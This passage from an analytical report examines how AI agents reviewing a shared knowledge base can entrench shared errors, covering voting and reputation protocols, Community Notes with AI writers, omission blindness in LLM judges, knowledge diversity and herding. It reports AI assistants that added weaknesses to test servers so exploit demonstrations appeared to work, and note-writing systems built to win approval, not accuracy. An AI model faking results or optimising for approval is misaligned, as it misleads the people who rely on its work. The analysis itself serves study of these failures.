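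The rule penalises an informed minority for objecting to the majority's errors. The ninety will not object to an error from their own corpus. A single objection from an archive user is enough to force a vote, but the vote then goes 90 to 10 for the error, and the objector loses reputation for having opposed the final decision.

Someone also has to notice a claim in time to object to it. If each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of seeing a claim before the deadline, there is an 11% chance that none does (0.8¹⁰). If only three may still review, the chance is 51%. If a minimum score has excluded all ten, every error from the corpus passes.

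A lack of objections is weak evidence for a claim, because a claim that ninety agents read and believed has the same status as one that nobody opened. Similarly, when a vote attracts too few reviewers, one option Johnson allows is to treat the lack of participation as a lack of objection.

Removing an accepted claim is harder than rejecting it in the first place. A dispute needs more reviewers and a larger margin than an ordinary vote, and an agent that files a dispute and loses also loses reputation. The new panel excludes the original reviewers, so nobody has to admit a mistake, but the replacements probably learned from the same corpus. If five agents are drawn at random from the hundred, archive users will form a majority less than 1% of the time.

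### Johnson's simulation

Johnson's 100 simulated agents were simple programs, not language models. In the milder of two scenarios, 40 were honest, 15 approved everything, 10 were malicious, 10 malfunctioned, 10 copied the voter with the highest reputation, 10 exploited the rules selectively, and 5 built up trust before abusing it. In the harsher scenario, 25 were honest and 20 were malicious.

The agents judged 1,000 chunks, each with a hidden quality score between 0 and 1. Half were good, scoring 0.7 or above, and the rest were mediocre or bad. Five agents reviewed each chunk. Johnson ran every version of the rules 30 times and measured precision, the share of accepted chunks that were good.

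| Rules | Precision, milder scenario | Precision, harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Protocol without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Weighted voting without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

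The full protocol beat a simple majority by 3.5 percentage points in the milder scenario and 6.7 in the harsher one. It also accepted more of the good chunks in the milder scenario, 99.4% compared with 97.1% for the majority. Even so, about one in six of the chunks it accepted was not good.

Hiding votes until the poll closed made the largest difference, 8.2 points in the milder scenario and 8.6 in the harsher one. Johnson concludes that designers should do this before they add anything more complicated. However, the size of the gain depends on how much the agents copy one another. A tenth of them were programmed to copy the most reputable voter whenever they could see its vote, and real models may copy more or less than that.

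Other parts of the protocol remain untested. The simulation left out acceptance without objection, although Johnson expects it to be the usual route. It modeled discussion only as a boost in accuracy for the agents that took part, and this made no significant difference. No agent broke enough rules to trigger the penalties.

The simulation's reputation system counted a vote as correct if it matched the weighted majority, whether or not the majority was right. To allow for mistaken majorities, Johnson had the software reverse this signal at random 15% of the time. But the reversals affect every agent alike. In the worked example, they would lower the ninety's expected score to 0.843 and the archive users' to 0.775, leaving the order unchanged.

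Agents also took a large penalty for approving a chunk that a later dispute removed. Johnson calls this the strongest correction in the system. It works only if a dispute succeeds, which cannot happen in the example while the ninety control the panels.

Rewarding consensus worked in the simulation because the honest agents could all see the right answer, so agreement was a good sign of accuracy. This may also explain why precision rose from 0.826 to 0.838 when Johnson removed a cap that kept reputation from concentrating in a few agents. But if the leading agents shared a false belief, giving them more influence would do harm.

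Johnson also argues more generally that honest agents will end up with higher scores than malicious ones. If honest agents hold most of the voting weight, decisions will match their votes and they will gain still more weight. Johnson admits that this is "circular", because it assumes the honest majority that the system is supposed to produce. At most, the argument shows that an honest majority will tend to last once established.

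Another gap in the argument is that honest agents vote for what they believe, while in the simulation they vote for what is true. All hundred agents in the worked example vote for what they believe, so they fully meet the argument's main condition, yet the knowledge base still accepts every error in the corpus. Johnson acknowledges that reviewers built on a single model would let their shared biases through under any protocol, but the simulation includes no such reviewers.

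### Agreement between raters who usually disagree

A ranking system can also reward only surprising agreement. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that correct or explain a post. Other contributors rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. The feature's designers call this bridging.

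The core of the published algorithm is a formula that predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software finds the numbers that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. No one defines in advance what the positions mean. Raters who tend to approve the same notes get similar positions, and on X the result is likely to resemble a political spectrum. The last term accounts for approval from like-minded raters. The note's helpfulness is the approval that remains, which largely determines whether X shows the note.

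For example, suppose raters form two equal camps with positions +1 and −1, the overall average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. If everyone in the first camp approves a note and everyone in the second rejects it, the note's helpfulness is 0, because a note position of 0.5 accounts for all the ratings. The formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. A note that 80% of each camp approves has a position of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.3.

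If language models did most of the rating, the rule could fail in several ways. In the simplest case, every rater would run on the same model, so there would be no camps to bridge and the formula would reduce to an average rating.

If ninety agents are trained on one corpus and ten use an archive, the ninety approve an error from the corpus and the ten reject it. The error's helpfulness score depends on where the formula places the zero point between the two camps. The error scores like a note with 50% approval if zero lies halfway between them, and like a note with 90% approval, as in a simple vote, if zero lies at the average rater's position.

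The ratings cannot determine which is right, because shifting every rater's position by the same amount and adjusting each note's helpfulness to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. The published algorithm resolves this by penalizing large values. The penalties on raters' positions pull the zero point towards the bigger camp, so a small minority has less protection than one of two equal camps. Even if the rule did block the error, it would also block the correction, which the ninety reject, and readers would find no answer instead of a wrong one.

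A ranking rule that rewards agreement between usual opponents works worst for a knowledge base when models disagree often, but about something irrelevant. Suppose half of a group of ninety models approve only claims with several references, and the other half accept one. This difference would cause most of the disagreement in the ratings, so the positions the rule assigns to the models would reflect it. If both halves learned the same wrong date for a bridge's opening, 1874, a well-referenced claim with that date would win approval from both, and the rule would rate it highly because opponents had agreed on it. The same can happen among people, since political opponents may share a misconception. The rule measures past disagreement, which does not guarantee separate sources of information.

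Johnson compared the protocol with Community Notes by replaying 202,315 real ratings of 1,670 notes. A simple majority reached the same verdict as Community Notes on 99.1% of the notes, and Johnson's protocol did so on 98.9%. Johnson selected only notes that Community Notes had finally classed as helpful or unhelpful, which leaves out notes on which the raters reached no consensus. Bridging and majority voting are most likely to differ on those notes, so the comparison may understate what bridging adds. Because the raters were people, Johnson treats the comparison as a check that the protocol behaves sensibly, not as evidence about groups of similar agents.

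### Notes written by AI

Language models now write many of the Community Notes on X, but people still rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour, arguing that trust in a note should come from the range of people who approve it, whether a person or a model wrote it. X accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025.

The latest figures come from the team that runs the programme at SpaceXAI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of notes rated helpful had risen by 86% about a year after AI writers arrived. The company's own system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X showed publicly, while receiving only 22% of the ratings.

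AI writers have their own reputation system. Each writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes, with some exceptions for notes that few people have rated. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may publish 500. If both use their full allowance, the first adds a net five helpful notes a day and the second adds 100, which is 20 times as many.

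The Community Writer is designed to win approval at every stage. One of its two writing models was further trained on Community Notes data. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that are rated poorly. New AI writers must also pass an automatic test that uses past ratings to predict how people will receive their notes. Raters reward accuracy to some extent, but these mechanisms select for approval, so a true note that people tend to dislike is less likely to be accepted and kept.

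Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues interpret the first figure as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. Speed may also have contributed, since the Community Writer submitted the first note on 60% of the posts that had a proposed note. A volunteer who finds an adequate note has less reason to write another, even if it would make a different point.

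A field test of a different AI writer gave less favourable results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.07% of the AI's notes reached helpful status, against 18.02% of human notes. But only 1.12% of the AI's notes were classed as unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human ones. Both differences could partly reflect how few people rated the AI's notes. The AI tended to submit later than people did, so its notes collected fewer ratings. The algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Both studies measure whether people approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate.

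Human raters can catch errors that the Community Writer's models share, but this protection would weaken if raters relied on the same models. X users already ask the chatbot Grok whether posts are true, and X counts those questions when it selects posts for AI writers to examine. The Community Writer also uses versions of Grok, so a rater who asked Grok about one of its notes would get much the same assessment that the note already gives.

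### Thousands of demonstrations and one mistake

Observed cases are harder to find than rules and simulations. Moltbook gives agents karma, but Chen and colleagues, who watched the site for a month, did not test whether agents with more karma were more accurate. An episode from October 2026 shows how one mistake can look like widespread confirmation, although it involves no reputation score.

On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, released fixes for two serious security flaws. Programmers rushed to post supposed demonstrations of an attack to GitHub, a code-sharing site. About ten hours after the flaws became public, Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, wrote that there were already thousands of these demonstrations and that none worked on an ordinary PHP server. Most had the same fault. They worked only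 on a test server with a separate weakness, which in some cases had been added by the AI assistant that wrote the demonstration.

Taylor argues that so many people could not have made such an odd mistake independently. They had left the decision to Claude or a similar assistant, so they all got the assistant's usual approach. Taylor calls these repeated choices "Decision Schelling Points", after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot communicate may still coordinate by picking the most obvious option. The comparison is loose, because the programmers were not trying to match one another.

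Taylor's account is one person's early impression. It links to three projects but does not say how many Taylor ran. Some authors may have copied published code, which would produce the same pattern. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), a security company's report from the same day, said only that the projects varied in how well they worked. The flaws themselves were real and dangerous, and a week later Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency had confirmed attacks using both.

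Taylor does not discuss the stars that GitHub users can give to projects they like, so the account is no evidence that the site's rankings favoured projects that failed. It is better evidence that counting projects can mislead, because anyone who took the thousands of demonstrations for separate tests would have counted the same faulty test many times. The projects also seemed to offer an external check, since each showed an attack succeeding on a server, but where the assistant had set up both the attack and the server, the result depended on the assistant alone.

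## How knowledge missing from the corpus stays missing

Votes, reputation scores and ratings apply only to claims that somebody has submitted. Suppose a ledger in the archive records that a flood closed the bridge for two years, and none of the hundred agents has read that page. The article on the bridge will leave out the flood, every reviewer will approve it, and the vote will look the same as if the flood had never happened.

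When a text leaves out a flood, a reviewer has no sentence to dispute and can catch the omission only by thinking of the flood unprompted. Agreement among agents doesn't reveal the omission either, because a hundred agents that have never heard of a flood agree as completely as a hundred that have searched the records and found none.

### Nothing in the text to check

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys by adding an item that did not belong or removing one that did. Models spotted the additions six to seven times as often as the missing items, but some of these detections were false alarms. Models flagged keys with a wrong addition 30 percentage points more often than error-free keys. They flagged keys with a missing item only 9 points more often than error-free keys, a difference small enough to be chance.

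Models that check medical notes show the same weakness. Some doctors now use software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation, and a second model may then check the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether a judge model scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge setups, the success rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% when it was a missing one. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among judges did not make omissions reliably detectable.

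It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive version of this checklist flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Doctors may not need a checklist. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

The checklist works because the transcript contains the missing fact. A reviewer of the bridge article has no transcript, and if it writes a checklist from its own training, the checklist will omit the flood too.

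### Absent, rare or left unsaid

An agent writing an article about a bridge might leave out a flood because its corpus never mentions it. The corpus might instead mention the flood on only one obscure page, too rarely for the model to recall it reliably. Or the model might answer correctly when asked about floods, but never mention them when writing about the bridge. The article omits the flood in each case. A better question can recover it if the model knows about it, but if the corpus never mentions the flood, the agent needs a new source.

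Recent events are the simplest example of knowledge missing from a corpus. Hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired, "That didn't happen." According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wired attributed this to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center were not convinced, because chatbots limited to their training data would have given outdated answers consistently, and these did not. The software could search the web but did not always do so.

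When a model fails to answer a question about a rare fact, it has often stored the fact but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and a question in the other might ask which band played its first concert at that club.

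The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. A page's popularity had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. When allowed to reason before answering, models built for extended reasoning recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed.

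Models could also recognise answers that they failed to produce. Questions in the reverse direction were harder for nearly all the models when they had to write the answer, but not when they chose from several options. A model acting as a reviewer might therefore accept a rare true claim from someone else that it would never have written. These results concern Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their corpora, so they do not show how much knowledge is missing from the corpora altogether.

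Models can leave out things they know. In the answer-key study, Chen and colleagues showed models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning first, models from the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.60 to 0.77 (1 is perfect) when they judged the words one at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to write out all the words that fit. GPT-5.1 closed almost the whole gap when it reasoned first, but few encyclopedia topics come with a rule that defines everything worth including. Post-training can also suppress material that the corpus contains, such as critical book reviews, which finished assistants seldom wrote.

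### Five reviewers and an unfamiliar truth

Suppose one of the ten agents with the archive reads the ledger, tells the other nine, and submits the claim about the flood. The software picks five of the hundred agents at random to review it, and a majority decides. If the ninety agents without the archive reject whatever they do not recognise, the claim passes only when the panel includes at least three archive users, which happens 0.7% of the time. A falsehood that the ninety believe and the ten reject passes 99.3% of the time, because only a panel with at least three archive users would reject it.

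Larger panels are less likely to accept the true claim. A single reviewer would accept it 10% of the time, and a panel of three 2.6% of the time. A panel of 21 could never accept it, because it would need 11 votes and only ten agents know about the flood. Under Johnson's rules, agents who voted for it would also lose reputation.

All this depends on reviewers rejecting unfamiliar claims. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Two judge models assessed about 3,300 claims each, and both rejected every true new fact that came without a source. They also rejected most correct updates to older facts, even those with a source that their instructions described as reliable. Both models were small (14 billion and 3 billion parameters), and stronger ones may be more open to evidence.

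The outcome changes a great deal if the ninety behave differently:

| What the ninety do with the flood claim | Chance that the panel accepts it |
|---|---|
| All reject it | 0.7% |
| All abstain, and the majority of votes cast decides | 42% |
| Each has a 20% chance of finding the ledger and otherwise rejects the claim | 14% |
| Each has a 50% chance of finding the ledger and otherwise rejects the claim | 59% |
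| Each has an 80% chance of finding the ledger and otherwise rejects the claim | 96% |

If reviewers abstain on claims they don't recognise, one archive user on the panel is enough to approve a claim that only the ten know. Abstaining would also help a false claim that ten agents happened to believe. In the 58% of cases where the panel has no archive user, nobody votes and the result depends on the default. If the default is to accept, the system accepts the report of the flood, along with any invention that no reviewer recognises. Abstention would not help the correct opening date of 1884, because the other ninety agents believe a different date and see no reason to abstain.

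Looking things up does distinguish truth from falsehood. If each of the ninety reviewers has a 50% chance of checking the archive, the panel accepts a falsehood from the corpus only 41% of the time instead of 99.3%. The figures in the table apply only if reviewers search independently. If they all use the same search engine and it does not cover the ledger, their searches will all fail.

A reviewer also needs a rule for searches that find nothing. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), language models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, and a separate model compared the claims with Wikipedia. In a random sample of articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. A reviewer that treated missing evidence as disproof would have rejected almost a third of the claims, very few of which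 Wikipedia contradicted. Some of the unsettled claims were presumably false, so accepting them all would not be safe either. *LLMpedia* puts them in a separate category, "insufficient", which a simple vote for or against does not allow.

### How many different claims a model makes

Researchers can measure the range of what a model includes, though they can't list everything it leaves out. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Each model wrote about 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and 125 were people and events from 12 countries. It answered 200 differently worded prompts on each topic, once from memory and once with help from web pages.

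The 1.7 million responses contained about 70 million claims, many of them repeats. To count distinct claims, the researchers went through several steps:

1. A language model split each response into short, separate claims.
2. Another program grouped claims that meant the same thing. Two claims matched if each one implied the other.
3. The researchers calculated what share of all the claims fell into each group.
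4. They combined these shares into a single score, called Hill–Shannon diversity.

If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the score is:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that makes four different claims equally often scores 4. If one of the four accounts for 85% of what it writes and the other three for 5% each, it scores only 1.8. A model can therefore make many different claims and still score low if it makes most of them rarely. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the variety of species in a habitat. Like ecologists, Wright and colleagues trimmed larger samples so that a model would not look more varied just because its sample was more complete.

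Counting claims avoids a weakness of the embedding comparisons described earlier, which can score contradictory sentences as similar. A sentence that calls the mathematician Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another that denies it have an embedding similarity of 0.94, but the grouping program keeps them apart. However, when the researchers tested a sample of the claims that the program had left ungrouped, they estimated that about 14% belonged in a group.

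### Web search, model size and retrieval

Wright and colleagues compared the models with Google search, using up to 40 pages from a search for each topic's name. These pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most diverse model. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news article about the study, says GPT-5 is 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16%. An earlier version of the study, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, reported that nearly all the models were less diverse than search, while the latest version reports that all of them were.

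The true gap may be larger, because the search pages were a less complete sample of what the web contains. Few people read 40 pages or ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways, so the comparison describes what many users would see collectively, not what one person learns from one question.

Newer models did better than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This is evidence against the view that models are steadily narrowing, at least up to August 2025. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers reanalysed the same responses with embeddings, which may help explain why other studies disagree about whether models are becoming more alike.

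Larger models were less diverse. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 219 points higher for diversity than medium-sized ones, and those with 27 billion or more scored about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same common statements. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. False claims count towards the score just as true ones do, so a model that invented a different birthplace for Napoleon each time would score higher.

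Retrieval had a much larger effect than size. In retrieval, software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval raised a model's score from about 940 to about 1,600 on average. Topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those about most other countries. Gains tended to be larger for countries whose topics returned more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, so they may have found less material about some countries. Retrieval can fill a gap in the corpus only if someone has published the missing facts where the search can find them.

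For eight countries, the study also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models covered significantly more of the English article's content for five countries, and they did not favour the local-language article for any country. The prompts were in English, so the result may not hold for prompts in Hindi or Korean, but it means that facts documented only in the local language are less likely to enter an English-language knowledge base.

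Other gaps are probably worse than these. Wright and colleagues chose country topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which excludes the obscure subjects that models are most likely to know little about.

### Whether models leave out the same things

A narrow range in each model would matter less if different models covered different subjects. Saeed and Razniewski found a good deal of variety between models. GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and kept following links from each new article. Only 20,417 subjects, or 7.3% of the combined list, appeared in the first 120,000 articles from all three models.

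That overlap makes the gaps look more different than they are. Each model followed its own links, and the comparison covers only each model's first 120,000 articles, although GPT-5-mini went on to write about a million. A model might therefore have written about many of the missing subjects later, or if someone had asked. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the models' knowledge does differ, citing earlier research in which changing the model altered the results far more than changing the starting point or repeating the run. But their figures can't show whether a model knew nothing about a missing subject or just hadn't written about it yet.

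A knowledge base would cover about 280,000 subjects if it accepted articles from any of the three models, but only 20,417 if it required all three to have chosen a subject independently.

### Three hundred writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, the study of writing systems mentioned earlier, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. On 172 of the 3,000 questions, all four models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

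Only 35 of the 172 were failures to recognise a feature that the key records as real. In the other 137, the models attributed a feature that the key says is absent, and 75 of those were claims that a script was used for religion. The study's published examples include eight of the 35 failures:

| Writing system | Feature that all four models denied |
|---|---|
| Morse code | Represents sounds |
| SignWriting, a notation for sign languages | Represents sounds |
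| Mongolian script | Runs from left to right |
| Adinkra symbols, from Ghana | Run from left to right |
| Japanese kamon, or family crests | Run from left to right |
| Japanese kamon | Arose independently |
| Ryukyuan Dāhan, a notation from southern Japan | Arose independently |
| Shavian alphabet, designed for English | Uses diacritics, or marks added to letters |

Several of these are debatable. Morse code represents letters, which represent sounds. Mongolian is written down the page in columns that go from left to right. The key is also doubtful where it records that Arabic and the Japanese script hiragana have no diacritics. Arabic can mark short vowels with small signs around the letters, and two short strokes turn the hiragana for *ka* into *ga*, so the models were arguably right on those two questions.

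The study acknowledges that a language model helped to code the key and that historians could reasonably dispute the answers about religion. Without the religion questions, 97 unanimous errors remain, made up of 62 invented features and the same 35 failures of recognition. The models do agree with each other, but some of the shared answers scored as errors may be correct.

If the key is broadly right, the models seldom denied a real feature and more often added a false one that fitted a familiar picture of non-Western scripts as sacred or pictorial. A reader would see a seemingly complete description, with no sign that anything was missing. The questions also named each feature, whereas a model writing an article about a script has to think of the features itself. The 35 failures therefore exclude features that the models would have recognised but never mentioned.

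## What changes when agents read one another's answers

So far, the hundred agents have answered without seeing one another's answers. On a site like Moltbook, an agent sees earlier posts and their scores before it writes. If it conforms to those posts, it can pick up an error that other agents learned in training and it did not.

Suppose the hundred agents vote in public, one after another, on whether the bridge opened in 1874. If the ten archive users switch to the majority answer, the claim passes 100 to 0 instead of 90 to 10. The knowledge base contains the same mistake either way, but the public vote removes the ten dissenting votes, which would have been the only sign of it.

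### How a cascade starts

An information cascade occurs when people set aside their own evidence because earlier people's choices seem to outweigh it. Economists developed the idea in two 1992 papers. Suppose each voter has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier votes but not the clues behind them.

1. The first voter has only its own clue and follows it.
2. The second voter also follows its own clue. If that clue contradicts the first vote, the two cancel out, and the next voter starts afresh.
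3. If the first two votes agree, the third voter has two clues on one side and at most one on the other. It joins the first two even if its own clue points the other way.
4. The fourth voter knows that the third would have voted the same way whatever its clue, so the third vote tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third voter and does the same, as does everyone after it.

A wrong cascade starts when both voters in a pair have wrong clues, which happens with probability 0.3², or 9%. A right one starts when both have right clues, with probability 0.7², or 49%. About 16% of cascades are therefore wrong (9 / (9 + 49)), however many voters follow. If a hundred such voters voted in secret, the majority would almost never be wrong.

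A shared starting bias makes a wrong cascade much more likely. When the corpus is wrong on a question, nine in ten agents start with the wrong answer, and the same calculation gives a wrong cascade about 99% of the time (0.81 / 0.82). This assumes that an archive user gives its own reading of the archive no more weight than another agent's vote. If it gave its reading more weight, it would keep its own answer for longer.

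*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) had language model agents judge, one after another, whether someone was spreading hate speech, and both of the runs it illustrates ended in a cascade. However, the model only turned text into a simple signal, and a fixed formula weighed that signal against earlier decisions. The formula could produce cascades with any source of signals, so the result is weak evidence of how readily models conform when they make the decision themselves.

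### Following the crowd on songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some participants could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and chose which to recommend.

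For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing how many recommendations each song had received so far. Another 16 groups of 720 agents each could see these counts. Eight of these 16 groups saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first.

When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations shifted away from those its agents had made without them. On a standard measure, this shift was about nine times as large as it had been for people when songs were listed in random order, and about four times as large when they were listed by popularity. Groups running on the same model also ended up with different favourites. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did.

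People's choices drifted back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not do so consistently. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity. However, groups of less susceptible models still did not reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music, while the models only read lyrics. There is also no correct song to recommend, so an agent that follows the crowd isn't making a factual mistake.

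Other experiments found less herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier test in which models read a summary of other agents' choices, such as how many had picked each option, but replaced the summary with a round-table discussion. Herding shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. *The PIMMUR Principles* argues that capable models had recognised the original test as a conformity experiment and behaved as it expected. But herding may also have shrunk because a discussion gives agents reasons to weigh and a count does not, and many real sites show counts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. How much models conform evidently depends on the task and on what they see of one another.

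### Why a familiar error is persuasive

The effect of peers' answers also depends on whether those answers are correct. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, read six simulated peers' answers and then answer again. The models changed 15.6% of their initially right answers to wrong ones when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the share of initially wrong answers that became right rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

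Part of the gap between the 47-point increase in models being misled and the 19-point increase in models being corrected comes from the baseline. In the split groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Unanimous peers misled models 62.9% of the time and corrected them 51.5% of the time, and some of that difference may arise because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The models also differed greatly. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether those peers were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer.

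Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, explain why the same model accepts some wrong answers and resists others. Before it reads a message, a model already gives each possible answer some probability. A message that proposes an answer raises that answer's probability, but the result still depends on where it started. With only two possible answers, their rule becomes:

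odds after the message = (odds before)ʷ × push

The odds are the probability of the proposed answer divided by the probability of the other answer. The push is the strength of the message, and w is the weight the model gives its earlier view. A perfectly rational reader would have a w of 1. In nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave their earlier view too little weight. The table shows what an illustrative push of 5 would do to a wrong answer.

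| Probability before the message | Probability after, if w = 1 | Probability after, if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 77% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% |

A low w makes a model more open to any wrong suggestion, but the error it already half believes remains much the more persuasive.

Kawada and Kellis had each of nine models attempt every arithmetic problem 48 times to find its most common wrong answer. They then put a wrong answer in the prompt, either as a tool's output or as a user's statement, and asked for the solution. All nine models accepted their own most common wrong answer more often than other wrong answers that were about as far from the correct one. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own 65.4% of the time and the others 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own 99% of the time and the others 63% to 66% of the time. Qwen3-4B had the smallest gap, 6 points,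 because it accepted almost any wrong answer.

Agents with the same training are especially risky advisers to one another, because each is likely to propose mistakes that the other already finds plausible. A random error of the same size would have less effect, so two advisers with the same error rate can do different amounts of damage.

Reading a wrong answer close to the right one can help models on problems they almost never solve alone, where it raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. But it cut the rate from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved alone, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved. In a knowledge base, the best-informed agents could therefore lose the most accuracy by reading the others' answers.

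A second message proposing the same answer influenced the models less than the first, and an exact repeat had little effect. Forty confirmations therefore need not be forty times as persuasive as one, but a single confirmation may be enough to persuade a model.

The models also adopted answers that they could recognise as wrong. In one set of logic problems, the twelve models tested adopted 93% to 100% of proposed solutions that broke the problem's conditions. When asked only to judge the same solutions, with room to work through them, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution when solving the problem, even though it rejected all of them as a judge. An agent that can review claims may therefore still fail to check the ones it reads while writing.

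### Copying on a public wiki

Researchers control what agents see in experiments, but they usually can't tell what agents saw on real sites. A record from June 2026 is an exception. Thousands of agents wrote on a small public wiki where they could see only the page they were editing and a feed of the latest edits across the site. The wiki kept every version of every page, so researchers can reconstruct what was visible before each edit.

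De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 wiki edits made under 1,201 usernames. They left out usernames that never wrote on the pages where agents worked on questions, but including them did not change the conclusions. Agents kept no memory between sessions, and the typical username was active for about two hours, so anything passed from earlier agents to later ones had to go through the wiki.

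Each newcomer chose a page, a name and a wording. Each time, its chance of picking an option was close to that option's share of what it could see.

About a third of the agents began by creating a page, and the rest added to an existing one. A page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines of the feed attracted about a fifth of these additions. Visibility in the feed mattered more than the number of past contributors. Among pages with similar numbers of past contributors, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. Among equally visible pages, having a few past contributors roughly doubled the chance, and having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

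A simple simulation reproduced how unevenly agents were spread across the wiki's pages. Each simulated agent created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 in the feed. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. Writing on a page returned it to the top of the feed, where the next agent was likely to pick it again, so crowds formed even though no simulated agent preferred popular pages.

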